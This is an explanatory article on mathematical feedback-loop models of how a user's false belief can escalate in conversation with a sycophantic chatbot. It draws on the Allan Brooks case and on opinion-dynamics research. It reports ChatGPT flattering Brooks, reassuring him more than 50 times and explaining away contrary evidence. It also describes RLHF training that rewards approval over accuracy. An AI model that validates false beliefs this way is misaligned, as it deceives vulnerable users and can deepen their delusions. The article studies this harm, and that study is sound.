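# Feedback-loop models of belief amplification between a user and a chatbot

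## The reported cases and the feedback hypothesis

A delusional spiral is a conversation with a chatbot in which a person's confidence in a false belief keeps rising over many exchanges. News reports of such conversations multiplied in 2025, and psychiatrists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists have since offered explanations. Some of these explanations treat the conversation as a feedback loop. The person voices a belief, the chatbot validates it, the validation makes the person surer, and the person returns with a stronger version. Feedback-loop models describe this process with equations or simulations, which researchers can use to work out under what conditions a belief levels off or keeps getting stronger. Much of the mathematics comes from older research on echo chambers and polarisation.

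Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, went through one of the best documented spirals in May 2025, when he was 47. He gave his whole ChatGPT history to reporters at The New York Times, whose account was also syndicated as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. The spiral began with a question about pi. Brooks remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Within days he believed that he had found a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments and power a levitation beam. He wrote to warn the US National Security Agency. Over 21 days and 300 hours he typed 90,000 words and received more than a million. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. He stopped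 believing this after he described it all to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true at close to zero.

Brooks had no history of mental illness, and clinicians disagree about whether he was ill that month. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional.

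Nobody knows how many people have had a similar experience. The longest list of cases belongs to the Human Line Project, a support and advocacy group. Étienne Brisson, a Canadian entrepreneur, co-founded it after a relative came to believe he was in love with his chatbot, and Brooks now works for it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cited the list when it had almost 300 cases. By May 2026 it had 414 cases from 31 countries, according to a BBC figure repeated in Asia Business Daily's *Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. The people affected or their families submit the cases, so the list can't show how common these experiences are, and it grows as the group becomes better known as well as when more spirals occur. According to Futurism, the group also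 supplied many of the chat logs that researchers have since analysed, so the way it finds people affects that research as well as the case count.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee counted differently. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that Zachary Bergson and colleagues looked at 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They classed 28, or 0.013%, as having a psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, as in delusions or hallucinations) linked to chatbot use. According to Lee's Korean summary of the study, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026), they searched the records for words to do with AI, kept the patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and then read the files by hand. This search misses patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots, so the true share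 may be higher. It would also miss people like Brooks, whose own therapist saw no psychosis. The Vanderbilt figure is the more reliable of the two, but it is narrower because it counts only patients diagnosed with psychosis.

### Why chatbots agree

The chatbot's part in the supposed loop is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and validate what the user says, whether or not it is true. Sycophancy is usually attributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, after a model has learned to predict text, people score samples of its replies, and further training makes highly scored replies more likely. People tend to favour information that supports what they already believe, and validation feels good in the moment, so an agreeable reply can earn a high score without being accurate. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call the result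 a proxy failure, because developers want replies that serve the user but measure approval instead, and the model gets better at winning approval.

The tendency can vary a good deal between versions of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so fawning that users complained, and the company withdrew it within days. Brooks asked his question about pi on 6 May, after the withdrawal, and the chatbot still agreed with him often. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran the company's safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages between Brooks and the chatbot. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he found unwavering agreement in 86% of the chatbot's messages and flattery about Brooks's uniqueness in 91%.

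Users do notice sycophancy, but often by testing the chatbot on something they can already judge. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions and found people testing ChatGPT with business ideas they knew to be bad, or asking it to judge writing whose quality they already knew. Brooks, who had left school early, could not test what he was hearing about a new theory of numbers in this way.

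### The loop and the rival account

Dohnány and colleagues posted their argument as a preprint in July 2025 and published it in *Nature Mental Health* in March 2026. They argue that the harm comes from the way the user's biases and the chatbot's tendencies act on each other, and that neither explains the cases alone. They call this interaction bidirectional belief amplification. A user voices a suspicion or a grand idea. The chatbot, which bases each reply on the conversation so far, adapts to it and restates it in fluent, confident prose. The user takes this for the opinion of a knowledgeable outsider and becomes more certain. The user then states the belief more firmly, and the chatbot builds its next reply on that statement.

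They compare the outcome to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. They use a chatbot's "belief" as shorthand for its capacity to play the part of someone who holds that belief, so the comparison does not require the chatbot to believe anything. They expect the loop to be strongest in people who form confident beliefs on little evidence, as many people with psychosis do, and in people who are isolated and so rarely hear a second opinion.

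The feedback hypothesis is a stronger claim than that chatbots are persuasive, because it requires influence in both directions. Each direction needs its own evidence. A small test by the Times reporters bears on the user's influence over the chatbot. They gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from Brooks's conversation and asked each to write the next reply. Both models endorsed the breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. Yet Gemini had dismissed the same story when Brooks described it in a new chat. What a chatbot will endorse thus seems to depend heavily on what the conversation already contains. The effect of validation on the user is harder to judge from a transcript, which records what he typed but not how far he believed it. Dohnány and colleagues support their hypothesis with a simulation, but it uses a language model in place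 of the human.

Some researchers include the feedback loop in the definition of a delusional spiral. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) describe these spirals as episodes in which worrying human and chatbot behaviours reinforce each other over time. It seems better to define a spiral by rising confidence alone, because including the loop makes the rival account false by definition, and that account deserves consideration.

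On that account, the delusion would have developed anyway, and the chatbot only supplied its content. Earlier delusions about technology offer some support for this. Milton notes that psychiatric patients in Vienna in the 1910s claimed that projectors and X-rays controlled them, and that later patients said the same of radio and television. These delusions are not taken as evidence that the technologies cause psychosis. In the Vanderbilt records, Bergson and colleagues found 28 other patients who had delusions about AI but showed no sign of ever having used it. Among the 28 who had used chatbots, the team judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in only three and worsened existing symptoms in 18. Seventeen of these 28 users were in their first episode of psychosis, a time when delusions form and harden whether or not the patient uses a chatbot.

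Defenders of the feedback hypothesis reply that a chatbot, unlike a radio, responds to the user. In an article at the Pulitzer Center, the neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak grants that delusions about machines are old, but thinks they are now probably "happening with the machines" for the first time. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, makes a similar point in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. He and his colleagues examined 17 cases reported in the media and found clear delusional beliefs, but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought that would suggest a chronic illness such as schizophrenia.

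*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) reports a case that is harder to explain on the rival account. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, used ChatGPT intensively for eight weeks while writing his master's thesis. He became convinced that he had a method of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently supported this belief. He was eventually admitted to a psychiatric ward. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time. However, this is a single case, and first manic episodes quite often occur at that age without a trigger.

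The Vanderbilt figures are weaker evidence for the rival account than they appear. The feedback hypothesis does not require a user who was healthy to begin with, since a feedback loop would also worsen existing problems. The rival account is right only if these patients would have become just as ill without the chatbot, and hospital records cannot settle that because they include no comparison group. Twenty-four of the 28 patients came to the hospital after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for sycophancy, in May 2024, but the timing does not settle the question either, because chatbots were also gaining users throughout those years.

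Brooks's recovery is perhaps more telling. A clinical delusion survives contrary evidence, and his had survived his brother's alarm and the silence of dozens of experts, both of which ChatGPT explained away for him. But it collapsed after he spent about half an hour carrying messages between ChatGPT and Gemini. His belief seems to have depended on steady validation. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American that both accounts can be true, since a chatbot can set off delusions without creating the biological proneness to them. If so, the remaining question is how much the loop adds, and for whom.

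### Belief as a number

Showing whether a belief runs away requires a way to measure it. Most of the models use probability, with Bayes' rule as the standard of good reasoning. Suppose a woman thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. She then finds a piece of evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by three, which makes them 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Two more pieces of the same strength, each independent of the others, would raise her odds first to 9 to 1, or 90%, and then to 27 to 1, or a little over 96%.

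The multiplier is the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and for that reason many of the models work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

Each piece of evidence in the example adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to her log-odds. In probability, these equal steps shrink from 25 percentage points to 15 to 6 as she nears certainty.

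The same calculation shows how many weak reassurances could persuade a sceptic. Suppose she starts by giving the claim one chance in a thousand, a log-odds of about −6.9, and treats each reassuring reply as fresh evidence that is 1.2 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Each reply adds 0.18 to the log-odds. Fifty replies, roughly the number Brooks asked for, add 9.1 and leave her about 90% sure. These figures are only illustrative, but her mistake may be in the 1.2. If the chatbot would have reassured her whether or not the claim was true, the likelihood ratio is 1, each reply adds 0, and fifty replies should leave her where she started.

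This arithmetic describes conviction, meaning how probable a person holds a claim to be. Other models track a position on a scale, such as how extreme an opinion is or how paranoid a message sounds, and models fitted to chat logs track how often someone voices delusional ideas. These three quantities are easily confused, but they changed separately in Brooks's case. His claims grew more extreme almost daily, from a new arithmetic to broken encryption to a message from aliens, while his conviction wavered enough for him to keep asking whether he was crazy. When his brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks began to voice the belief less but held it as firmly as before, writing to ChatGPT that he was "downplaying it to him now".

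Chandra and colleagues assume that what their simulated user says tracks what the user believes, so a user who is 70% sure of a claim asserts it in seven rounds out of ten on average. This is a reasonable simplification, but real people also say things to test a chatbot or to play along with it.

Such a model can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a spiral. Chandra and colleagues give their user flawless reasoning, so if she can still spiral, we can explain how a spiral could happen without assuming stupidity or illness. They can also rerun the same conversations without the sycophancy, which no clinician can do with a patient. The model cannot show how common spirals are. The share of simulated conversations that end in delusion depends on settings such as the strength of the evidence and the length of the conversation, which the modellers choose without survey data from users. A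 mechanism that can produce a spiral also may not be the cause of a given case, since an illness that would have run its course anyway could have the same result. Dohnány and colleagues call many parts of their proposal speculative and say that the prevalence of the phenomenon is unclear. Chung and colleagues (2026), writing on harms reported in the media, think systematic research and formal safety monitoring are needed to find out whether those reports match any clinical risk that doctors can verify.

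## Opinion-dynamics models reduced to two speakers

Psychologists and statisticians wrote equations for mutual influence decades before people talked to chatbots. Their field, opinion dynamics, represents each person's view as a number and gives a rule for how that number changes when people talk. Most of the work concerns groups, but the rules also apply to two speakers. Applying them to one user and one chatbot shows which assumptions can produce a delusional spiral.

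### Averaging

In the simplest rule, each person moves to a weighted average of everyone's views, including their own. The psychologist John French used a version of it in 1956 to study power in groups. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a more general form to help a panel of experts agree on a probability, and the rule is usually named after him.

For two parties, let U be the probability that the user gives to a claim, and C the probability that the chatbot's replies convey. After each exchange:

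new U = (1 − a) × U + a × C

new C = d × U + (1 − d) × C

The user gives the chatbot weight a, and the chatbot gives the user weight d (for deference). Both weights lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the user starts at 0.8 and the chatbot at 0.2, with a = 0.3 and d = 0.6. After one exchange, the user is at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the chatbot is at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. After the second, they are at 0.602 and 0.596, and with further exchanges both approach 0.6. This is closer to the user's starting view because the chatbot defers twice as much as the user does.

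If two speakers start at 0.2 and 0.8 and each moves to a weighted average of both views, neither can ever go above 0.8, whatever the weights. A weighted average of two numbers lies between them, so both views stay between 0.2 and 0.8 after the first exchange and every later one. If each speaker adopted the other's view outright, they would swap views at every exchange. If both start at 0.8, neither moves. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, give the general result that in a group of any size, the highest opinion never rises and the lowest never falls.

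Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) proved a related theorem in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*. Averaging never increases the sum of squared differences of opinion between people who influence each other, however strongly they prefer like-minded company. The limit on the range of opinions matters more for a delusional spiral, because a user and a chatbot that endorse the same falsehood have no disagreement to measure.

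These results troubled sociologists, who saw communities dividing into hostile camps. In 1964 Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" to get this division from a model. The later models are partly answers to his question, and some of those answers also apply to a conversation between two speakers.

### Anchors

In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness. In their rule each person keeps being drawn back to a fixed starting view:

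new view = λ × (weighted average of current views) + (1 − λ) × first view

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the person's susceptibility to influence. At λ = 1 the rule is DeGroot's, and at λ = 0 the person never changes their opinion. If the user and chatbot in the example both have λ = 0.8, the user settles at about 0.64 and the chatbot at about 0.51. They influence each other but still disagree, as people often do. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that experiments with small and medium-sized groups support this model, and that such support is unusual in the field.

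We can model a sycophantic chatbot as a speaker with no anchor by setting its λ to 1 and leaving the user's at 0.8. Its stance stops moving only when it matches the user's. Once the two match, the only remaining pull on the user is towards the user's own initial view of 0.8, so both end there, in complete agreement but without escalation. The weights a and d affect how fast they get there but not the end point, provided that the chatbot gives the user some weight.

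The chatbot's initial scepticism lowers the user's confidence to 0.66 in the first exchange. That confidence then climbs to about 0.76 after ten exchanges and 0.79 after twenty. The user is only recovering from the early drop, but someone who saw only the later messages would miss this. A rising curve is better evidence of amplification if it passes the user's starting point.

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a language model discuss a fictional person called Noah for 20 rounds, each copy starting with a different opinion of him. They repeated this with five models and fitted both rules to the results. The average λ ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, so first opinions kept at most 18% of the weight in each round. This fits the view that a chatbot has a weak anchor,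 but the instructions told the models to combine the others' messages with their own opinions, so the setup itself produced some of the compliance. The rule also fitted Mistral Large worst, so its estimate is the least certain.

The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) sets out another reading of Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, in which the anchor is a fixed private opinion and only the expressed opinion changes. This reading fits Brooks's dealings with his brother, to whom he played down a belief he still held. However, it cannot describe a spiral, because it does not let the private conviction change.

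All these limits assume that each party passes on its view accurately. Suppose instead that the chatbot always restates the user's view 0.05 too high. A user with λ = 0.8 and a = 0.3 who starts at 0.8 now settles at 0.86, above where either party began. A user with no anchor rises by 0.015 with every exchange until the chatbot reaches the top of the scale. Small exaggerations are therefore enough to break the rule against extremity, and their effect depends on the user's anchor. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports such distortions in simulated groups. When putting an assigned view into words, GPT models overstated it in both directions, while a Llama model shifted it downward. The distortions could build up into a confident but wrong consensus in groups that only averaged, while groups with anchors mostly absorbed them.

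### Biased listeners

Listeners can also make their own views more extreme. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same inconclusive evidence to people on opposite sides of an issue, and both sides became more extreme in their views. People tended to accept the evidence that suited them and criticize the rest, which psychologists call biased assimilation.

Dandekar and colleagues turned it into an update rule. Let x be a person's support for a claim, from 0 to 1, and s the support expressed by their sources. Let w be the weight they give their own view, and b the strength of their bias. Then:

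new x = [w·x + xᵇ·s] / [w + xᵇ·s + (1 − x)ᵇ·(1 − s)]

The person multiplies support for the claim by xᵇ and opposition to it by (1 − x)ᵇ, so someone who leans towards the claim discounts the opposition more heavily. If b is 0, the person discounts neither side and the rule becomes DeGroot's averaging.

When the sources stay fixed, the outcome depends on a threshold:

x̂ = s^(1/(1−b)) / [s^(1/(1−b)) + (1 − s)^(1/(1−b))]

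If b is below 1, the person drifts to x̂ and stays there. If b is above 1, a person who starts above x̂ moves towards complete support, and one who starts below it moves towards complete rejection. For example, if b = 2, w = 1 and the sources are evenly balanced (s = 0.5), the threshold x̂ is also 0.5. Someone who starts at 0.8 still moves to 0.84, then 0.87, and on towards 1.

For b = 2 the threshold simplifies to 1 − s, so the more the sources support a claim, the less initial belief a person needs to end up fully convinced. With sources at 0.9, a person who starts at 0.15 will end up fully convinced. With sources at 0.2, anyone who starts below 0.8 will end up rejecting the claim.

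Unlike a fixed source, a sycophantic chatbot changes its support as the user's opinion changes. If its support matches the user's, then s = x, and any bias above zero, rather than only b > 1, moves a user who starts above 0.5 towards certainty. With a mild bias of b = 0.5, a user at 0.8 would drift back to 0.5 under balanced sources, but a mirroring chatbot moves the same user to 0.84 in one exchange. A user who gives a strange idea a 30% chance would drop it, because the chatbot would mirror the doubt too. To turn a passing suspicion into a conviction, the chatbot has to favour whatever idea the user brings up, even when the user doubts it.

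Dandekar and colleagues designed their rule to reproduce the 1979 finding, so reproducing that finding is not further evidence for the rule. They proposed experiments with people as a next step. Until someone measures the bias parameter b in conversations with chatbots, the rule shows only that hearing their own opinion repeated back is enough to make a slightly biased listener's views escalate, not that this happened to Brooks.

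### New arguments for an old opinion

Averaging leaves out the reasons that people give each other. Suppose two friends each have a different piece of the 3-to-1 evidence from the earlier example, so both are 75% sure. They stay at 75% if they only average their opinions, but both go to 90% if they share their evidence.

Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, built a model around this difference. Many earlier models had produced extreme camps by assuming that people move away from those they dislike, but the evidence for this is mixed, and a chatbot that always agrees would give the user nothing to move away from. In Mäs and Flache's model, an opinion is the average of the arguments a person has in mind, counting +1 for each argument in favour and −1 for each against. Someone with four in favour and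 two against has an opinion of (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. In each exchange, the listener picks up one argument from a partner and forgets the one that has gone unmentioned longest. If a partner who is also at 0.33 supplies a new argument in favour, and it displaces one against, the listener's opinion rises to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, which is more extreme than either person's opinion before the exchange.

In one simulation, 100 people all began exactly neutral, with different sets of five arguments on each side. After 30,000 exchanges, nearly all of them had moved to one extreme or the other, but only because they strongly preferred partners with similar opinions. In groups of 20 with little or no such preference, every run ended in consensus because people kept hearing counter-arguments.

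Mäs and Flache then tested the idea on 96 people, in groups of eight, who had to decide where between two towns to build a leisure centre. Each participant talked by computer to three partners who leaned the same way and then to four who leaned the other way. Some saw only their partner's opinion, some only an argument, and some both. During the like-minded rounds, the two sides grew further apart only where participants exchanged arguments. Seeing a partner's agreement had no significant effect. Talking to the other side brought opinions back together in all three conditions.

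Like-minded participants in the experiment all held the same single counter-argument, so any new argument they heard had to support their own side. The researchers also excluded six of their 18 sessions because the starting opinions had not come out as planned. The results are good evidence that one-sided arguments can push people's opinions further than agreement alone, but they don't show how one-sided ordinary conversations are.

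Two people eventually share all the same arguments, and then neither can move the other, which is why consensus is stable in the model. A chatbot, however, can compose another argument whenever the user asks. A user who has two arguments in favour and one against, and who forgets nothing, starts at 0.33. Three new supporting arguments raise this to 0.67, and 17 instead of three would raise it to 0.9. The calculation counts all 17 as new, but some may be the same point in different words. Such repeats inflate confidence only if the user fails to notice them.

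On this account, long replies full of reasons, such as Brooks received, should be more dangerous than bare flattery.

### A user and a news recommender

In the models so far, both parties talk. The nearest forerunner of the chatbot loop, *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018), instead models one reader and a news site that chooses articles for her. A later paper, *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), calls it one of the first models to close this loop.

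The reader's view runs from −1 to 1, and each article takes one side of the issue, at −1 or +1. Her view changes by a form of Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, with articles in place of a second speaker:

new view = α × first view + β × current view + γ × article

The three weights add up to 1. She is more likely to click on an article the closer it is to her view. The site counts her clicks and usually shows the side that has earned the higher click rate. With a small probability ε it shows the other side, in case her tastes have changed. If the positive side wins, her view settles on average at:

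[α × first view + γ × (1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ)

In one example, α and γ are both 0.15, ε is 0.05, and the reader's opinion starts at 0.30. It ends at around 0.60, whereas with articles chosen at random it would have averaged 0.15. Personalisation also raises her long-run click rate from 50% to 77%, so the site benefits from her more extreme view, although its designers sought only clicks. If early random choices happen to favour the negative side, the same reader can switch sides and end at −0.30.

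This does not break the averaging rule, because the articles were at the extremes from the start and the site only chose among them. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the reader's confirmation bias affects only her clicks, not how she absorbs the news, so the added extremity comes from the selection.

A chatbot changes several parts of this loop. Its user states a view outright and the next reply can address it directly, whereas the site had to infer the reader's leaning from clicks and could get it wrong. The site also kept showing some articles from the other side, and Rossi and colleagues found that more randomness made opinions less extreme but reduced clicks. A sycophantic chatbot does not routinely present the opposite case, though a user can ask for it.

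The biggest difference may be that a chatbot can write new material, whereas a news site can recommend only what someone has already published. The site's recommendations can be no more extreme than its most extreme article. No publisher had an article about Brooks's new mathematics, but ChatGPT could keep writing replies in support of it, including for claims he had not thought of when he first asked about pi. The limit can therefore rise during the conversation, which cannot happen in Rossi and colleagues' model.

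### An echo chamber of one

Dohnány and colleagues suggest that the loop they describe can put a user in a "single-person echo chamber". The models support only part of this description. In them, a chatbot that only repeats an unbiased user's views leaves that user's conviction unchanged. Conviction grows only if the chatbot adds something, such as exaggeration or new arguments, or if the user interprets its replies with some bias.

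A user talking to a chatbot still has like-minded company, but the chatbot comes to agree as it adapts to the conversation, whereas members of an ordinary echo chamber look for people who already agree with them. The user also still hears supporting arguments, possibly more than in a group. But the user's own messages helped to produce the chatbot's agreement, so it is weaker evidence than agreement among people who each found evidence separately, as members of a human group can.

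Many models isolate echo chambers through bounded confidence, a rule by which people ignore any view too far from their own. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) notes that the less difference people tolerate, the more separate clusters form. But Mäs and Flache found that clusters eventually merged if people had even a 1% chance of being influenced by someone outside their range. With only two speakers, there are no clusters to separate, so the user's isolation has to come from having few other people around or from no longer listening to them.

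Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, object that models of delusional spirals usually leave out those other people. They simulated a network in which sycophantic chatbots can hold each person in a false belief, while each person is also drawn towards their neighbours' views. Having neighbours did not help by itself, because they held the same false belief. The network recovered when a few well-connected people moved steadily towards the truth and ignored the pressure to conform. The simulation uses no data from real users, and these people succeed partly because the modellers made them immune to influence. Still, it suggests that being alone with a chatbot matters less than having nobody the user still believes whose view has an independent basis. Brooks's brother had an independent view, but Brooks gave him little weight. He did believe Gemini, which had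 not encountered his story before.

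## Loop gain, saturation and fixed points

In an averaging model, the weights each speaker gives to their own view and the other's add up to 1, which keeps both opinions within their starting range. Without that constraint, the user and the chatbot can push each other's opinions beyond that range. Whether they do depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small change in conviction.

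### The linear loop

Let u be the user's conviction, in log-odds above or below the level where it would rest without the chatbot. Let b be the amount of validation in the chatbot's replies, with 0 for a neutral reply. The simplest coupled model, in which each party's next state depends on the other's, is:

new u = ρu × u + α × b

new b = ρb × b + β × u

The two ρ's measure self-influence, the share of a party's current state that carries over to the next exchange, and both lie between 0 and 1. The cross-influences are α, the effect of validation on the user, and β, the effect of the user's conviction on the chatbot.

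To find the loop gain, suppose the user's conviction rises by 1 and stays there. Validation then builds up until the amount that fades at each exchange, (1 − ρb) × b, matches the amount the user adds, which is β. It therefore settles at β/(1 − ρb). By the same reasoning, each unit of steady validation raises conviction by α/(1 − ρu). The loop gain G is the product:

G = αβ / [(1 − ρu)(1 − ρb)]

If the loop gain G is below 1, a passing disturbance shrinks with each pass around the loop and dies out, so the resting state is stable. If G is above 1, the disturbance grows. A steady outside push, such as a friend who keeps encouraging the idea, has a lasting effect even when the loop is stable. The loop adds G times the push, then G² times, and so on, so the total effect is the push multiplied by 1 + G + G² + … = 1/(1 − G).

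For example, let both ρ's be 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.6. Then G = 0.18/0.25 = 0.72, and the loop multiplies the effect of a steady push by 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Suppose the user starts at 50% and a friend adds 0.1 to the log-odds at every exchange. Without the chatbot, the user would settle at log-odds of 0.2, or 55%. With it, the user settles at 0.71, or 67%. If the friend then stops, the effect takes about nine exchanges to fade by half, compared with one without the chatbot.

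Now raise β to 0.9, which makes the chatbot half as responsive again. G becomes 0.27/0.25 = 1.08, and conviction has nowhere to settle. It runs away slowly, with a long-run growth of about 2% per exchange. With the same friend and the same starting point, the two users compare as follows:

| Exchanges | Confidence at G = 0.72 | Confidence at G = 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 58% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% |
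| 20 | 64% | 78% |
| 50 | 67% | 99% |

The start of a conversation is therefore very weak evidence of whether the gain is above or below 1. A gain below 1 isn't safe either, because at G = 0.9 the loop multiplies a steady push tenfold, which could look much like a runaway over a few dozen exchanges.

In DeGroot's averaging, a user who takes a share a of the chatbot's view keeps 1 − a of their own, so α = 1 − ρu. The same holds for the chatbot, so G is exactly 1, the boundary value, whatever the weights. Friedkin and Johnsen's anchors bring G below 1, but the loop still amplifies. In the earlier example, a chatbot that always restated the user's view 0.05 too high moved an anchored user from 0.8 to 0.86. If the chatbot had kept repeating 0.85 instead of following the user upwards, the user would have stopped at 0.83, so the loop more than doubled the effect of the exaggeration.

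The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson used equations of this kind to model arms races, in work he began while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. In his model, each country builds weapons in response to the other's and slows down as its own spending exhausts it. The race escalates without limit if the product of the two countries' reaction rates exceeds the product of their "fatigue" rates, which is equivalent to G > 1. Richardson remarked that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

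*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reviews researchers' attempts to use these equations, and most of the difficulties they met would carry over to chatbots. Richardson took the exponential growth of military spending between 1908 and 1914 as support for his model. But spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country alone, or because both countries are reacting to a third. Similarly, a user with ρu above 1 would spiral without any help from the chatbot, as the rival account of delusional spirals supposes, and the rising curve would look the same.

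The parameters were also hard to interpret. Smith notes that the fatigue rate could stand for exhaustion, the speed of adjustment to a target or bureaucratic inertia, so nobody could tell whether an estimate of it was sensible. 1 − ρu is just as hard to interpret, since conviction might fade through forgetting, private doubts or talking to other people. Decades of attempts to estimate the equations produced limited evidence that they were stable. India and Pakistan fitted the pattern better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around when both countries went nuclear.

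### Why growth levels off

The runaway user in the table would reach a log-odds of about 15 after 100 exchanges, or odds of four million to one. Brooks gave up his belief in a new mathematics after half an hour with a second chatbot, which someone that certain would be unlikely to do. The chatbot's side is also limited, because a reply can at most agree completely. A realistic loop therefore needs saturation, meaning that amplification weakens as beliefs become extreme.

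Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, put the limit into the influence that one person has on another. They use the function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises almost in proportion near zero and flattens out at +1 and −1. For two speakers with views x and y who are always in contact, their equations reduce to:

dx/dt = −x + K × tanh(c × y)

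dy/dt = −y + K × tanh(c × x)

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, x = 0 is a neutral view, and the sign of x shows which side the speaker takes. K is the strength of social influence. The number c determines how much influence a mild opinion has, and Baumann and colleagues interpret it as how controversial the topic is. The term −x makes a speaker who hears from nobody drift back to neutral.

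Near zero, K × tanh(c × y) is roughly Kc × y. Each speaker multiplies a small leaning by Kc, so the gain around the whole loop is (Kc)², and the neutral state becomes unstable when Kc passes 1. With K = 2 and c = 1, if one speaker holds steady at 0.1, the other moves to 0.2, so small leanings grow. If one holds at 1.9, the other moves only to 1.91, and if one holds at 3, the other drops to 1.99. Two speakers who start slightly on the same side of zero therefore both settle at about 1.92. This is a fixed point, a state that the equations leave unchanged, and it is stable because small disturbances die out. There is a matching one at −1.92. The system is bistable, meaning it has two stable states with a threshold between them, here at zero.

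Just above the threshold, the stable states are still moderate. With K = 1.1 they lie at ±0.55, and they move outwards as K increases. Mathematicians call this pattern a supercritical pitchfork bifurcation, because one stable state splits into two that spread apart like the prongs of a fork.

For a chatbot, c is perhaps best understood as its readiness to fully endorse a faint suspicion. Time spent talking should matter too. In Baumann and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 people, more frequent contact lowers the level of controversy at which the neutral state breaks down, because opinions have less time to fade between conversations. So the same user and chatbot could be below the threshold at an hour a week and above it at the 14 hours a day that Brooks averaged. The simulations also reproduce a pattern in Twitter debates on abortion, gun control and Obamacare, where the most active users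 held the most extreme views. This only weakly supports the mechanism, because people with extreme views may simply post more.

The two-speaker version is older than the network model. In *Dynamics of two-actor cooperation-competition conflict models*, Liebovitch, Naudot and colleagues (2008) used it for conflicts between people, groups or nations, and chose tanh partly to stop the two states "escaping to infinity". They found that if the influence is weaker than each actor's resistance to change, both end up neutral, and you can't tell from the final state that they ever affected each other. If the influence is stronger, both go to the same extreme, in either direction. In that case, with equal strengths, a user who starts at +1 (leaning towards a claim) and a chatbot that starts at −2 (leaning against it) would both end up against it.

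A user and a chatbot are unlikely to be equally influential. Jacobo-Villegas, Nava-Sedeño and Obregón-Quintana (2025), in *Asymmetric Outcomes in Two-Actor Conflict Dynamics*, worked out the case in which every parameter can differ between the two actors. A split again occurs when the product of the two influences exceeds the product of the two resistances. A user who is hard to persuade can therefore still be caught in a loop if the chatbot is responsive enough. The two usually end on the same side with different intensities, so a chatbot could sustain a user's belief while expressing it more mildly.

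Jacobo-Villegas and colleagues also proved that the two speakers cannot cycle endlessly between belief and doubt. In these models, the loop alone could not have produced Brooks's 50 or more requests for a reality check, so his doubts would have to come from outside events or chance. If one party always opposes the other's view, both return to neutral, however strong the influences are. A chatbot built to contradict its user would therefore prevent spirals, but it would talk people out of true beliefs as readily as false ones.

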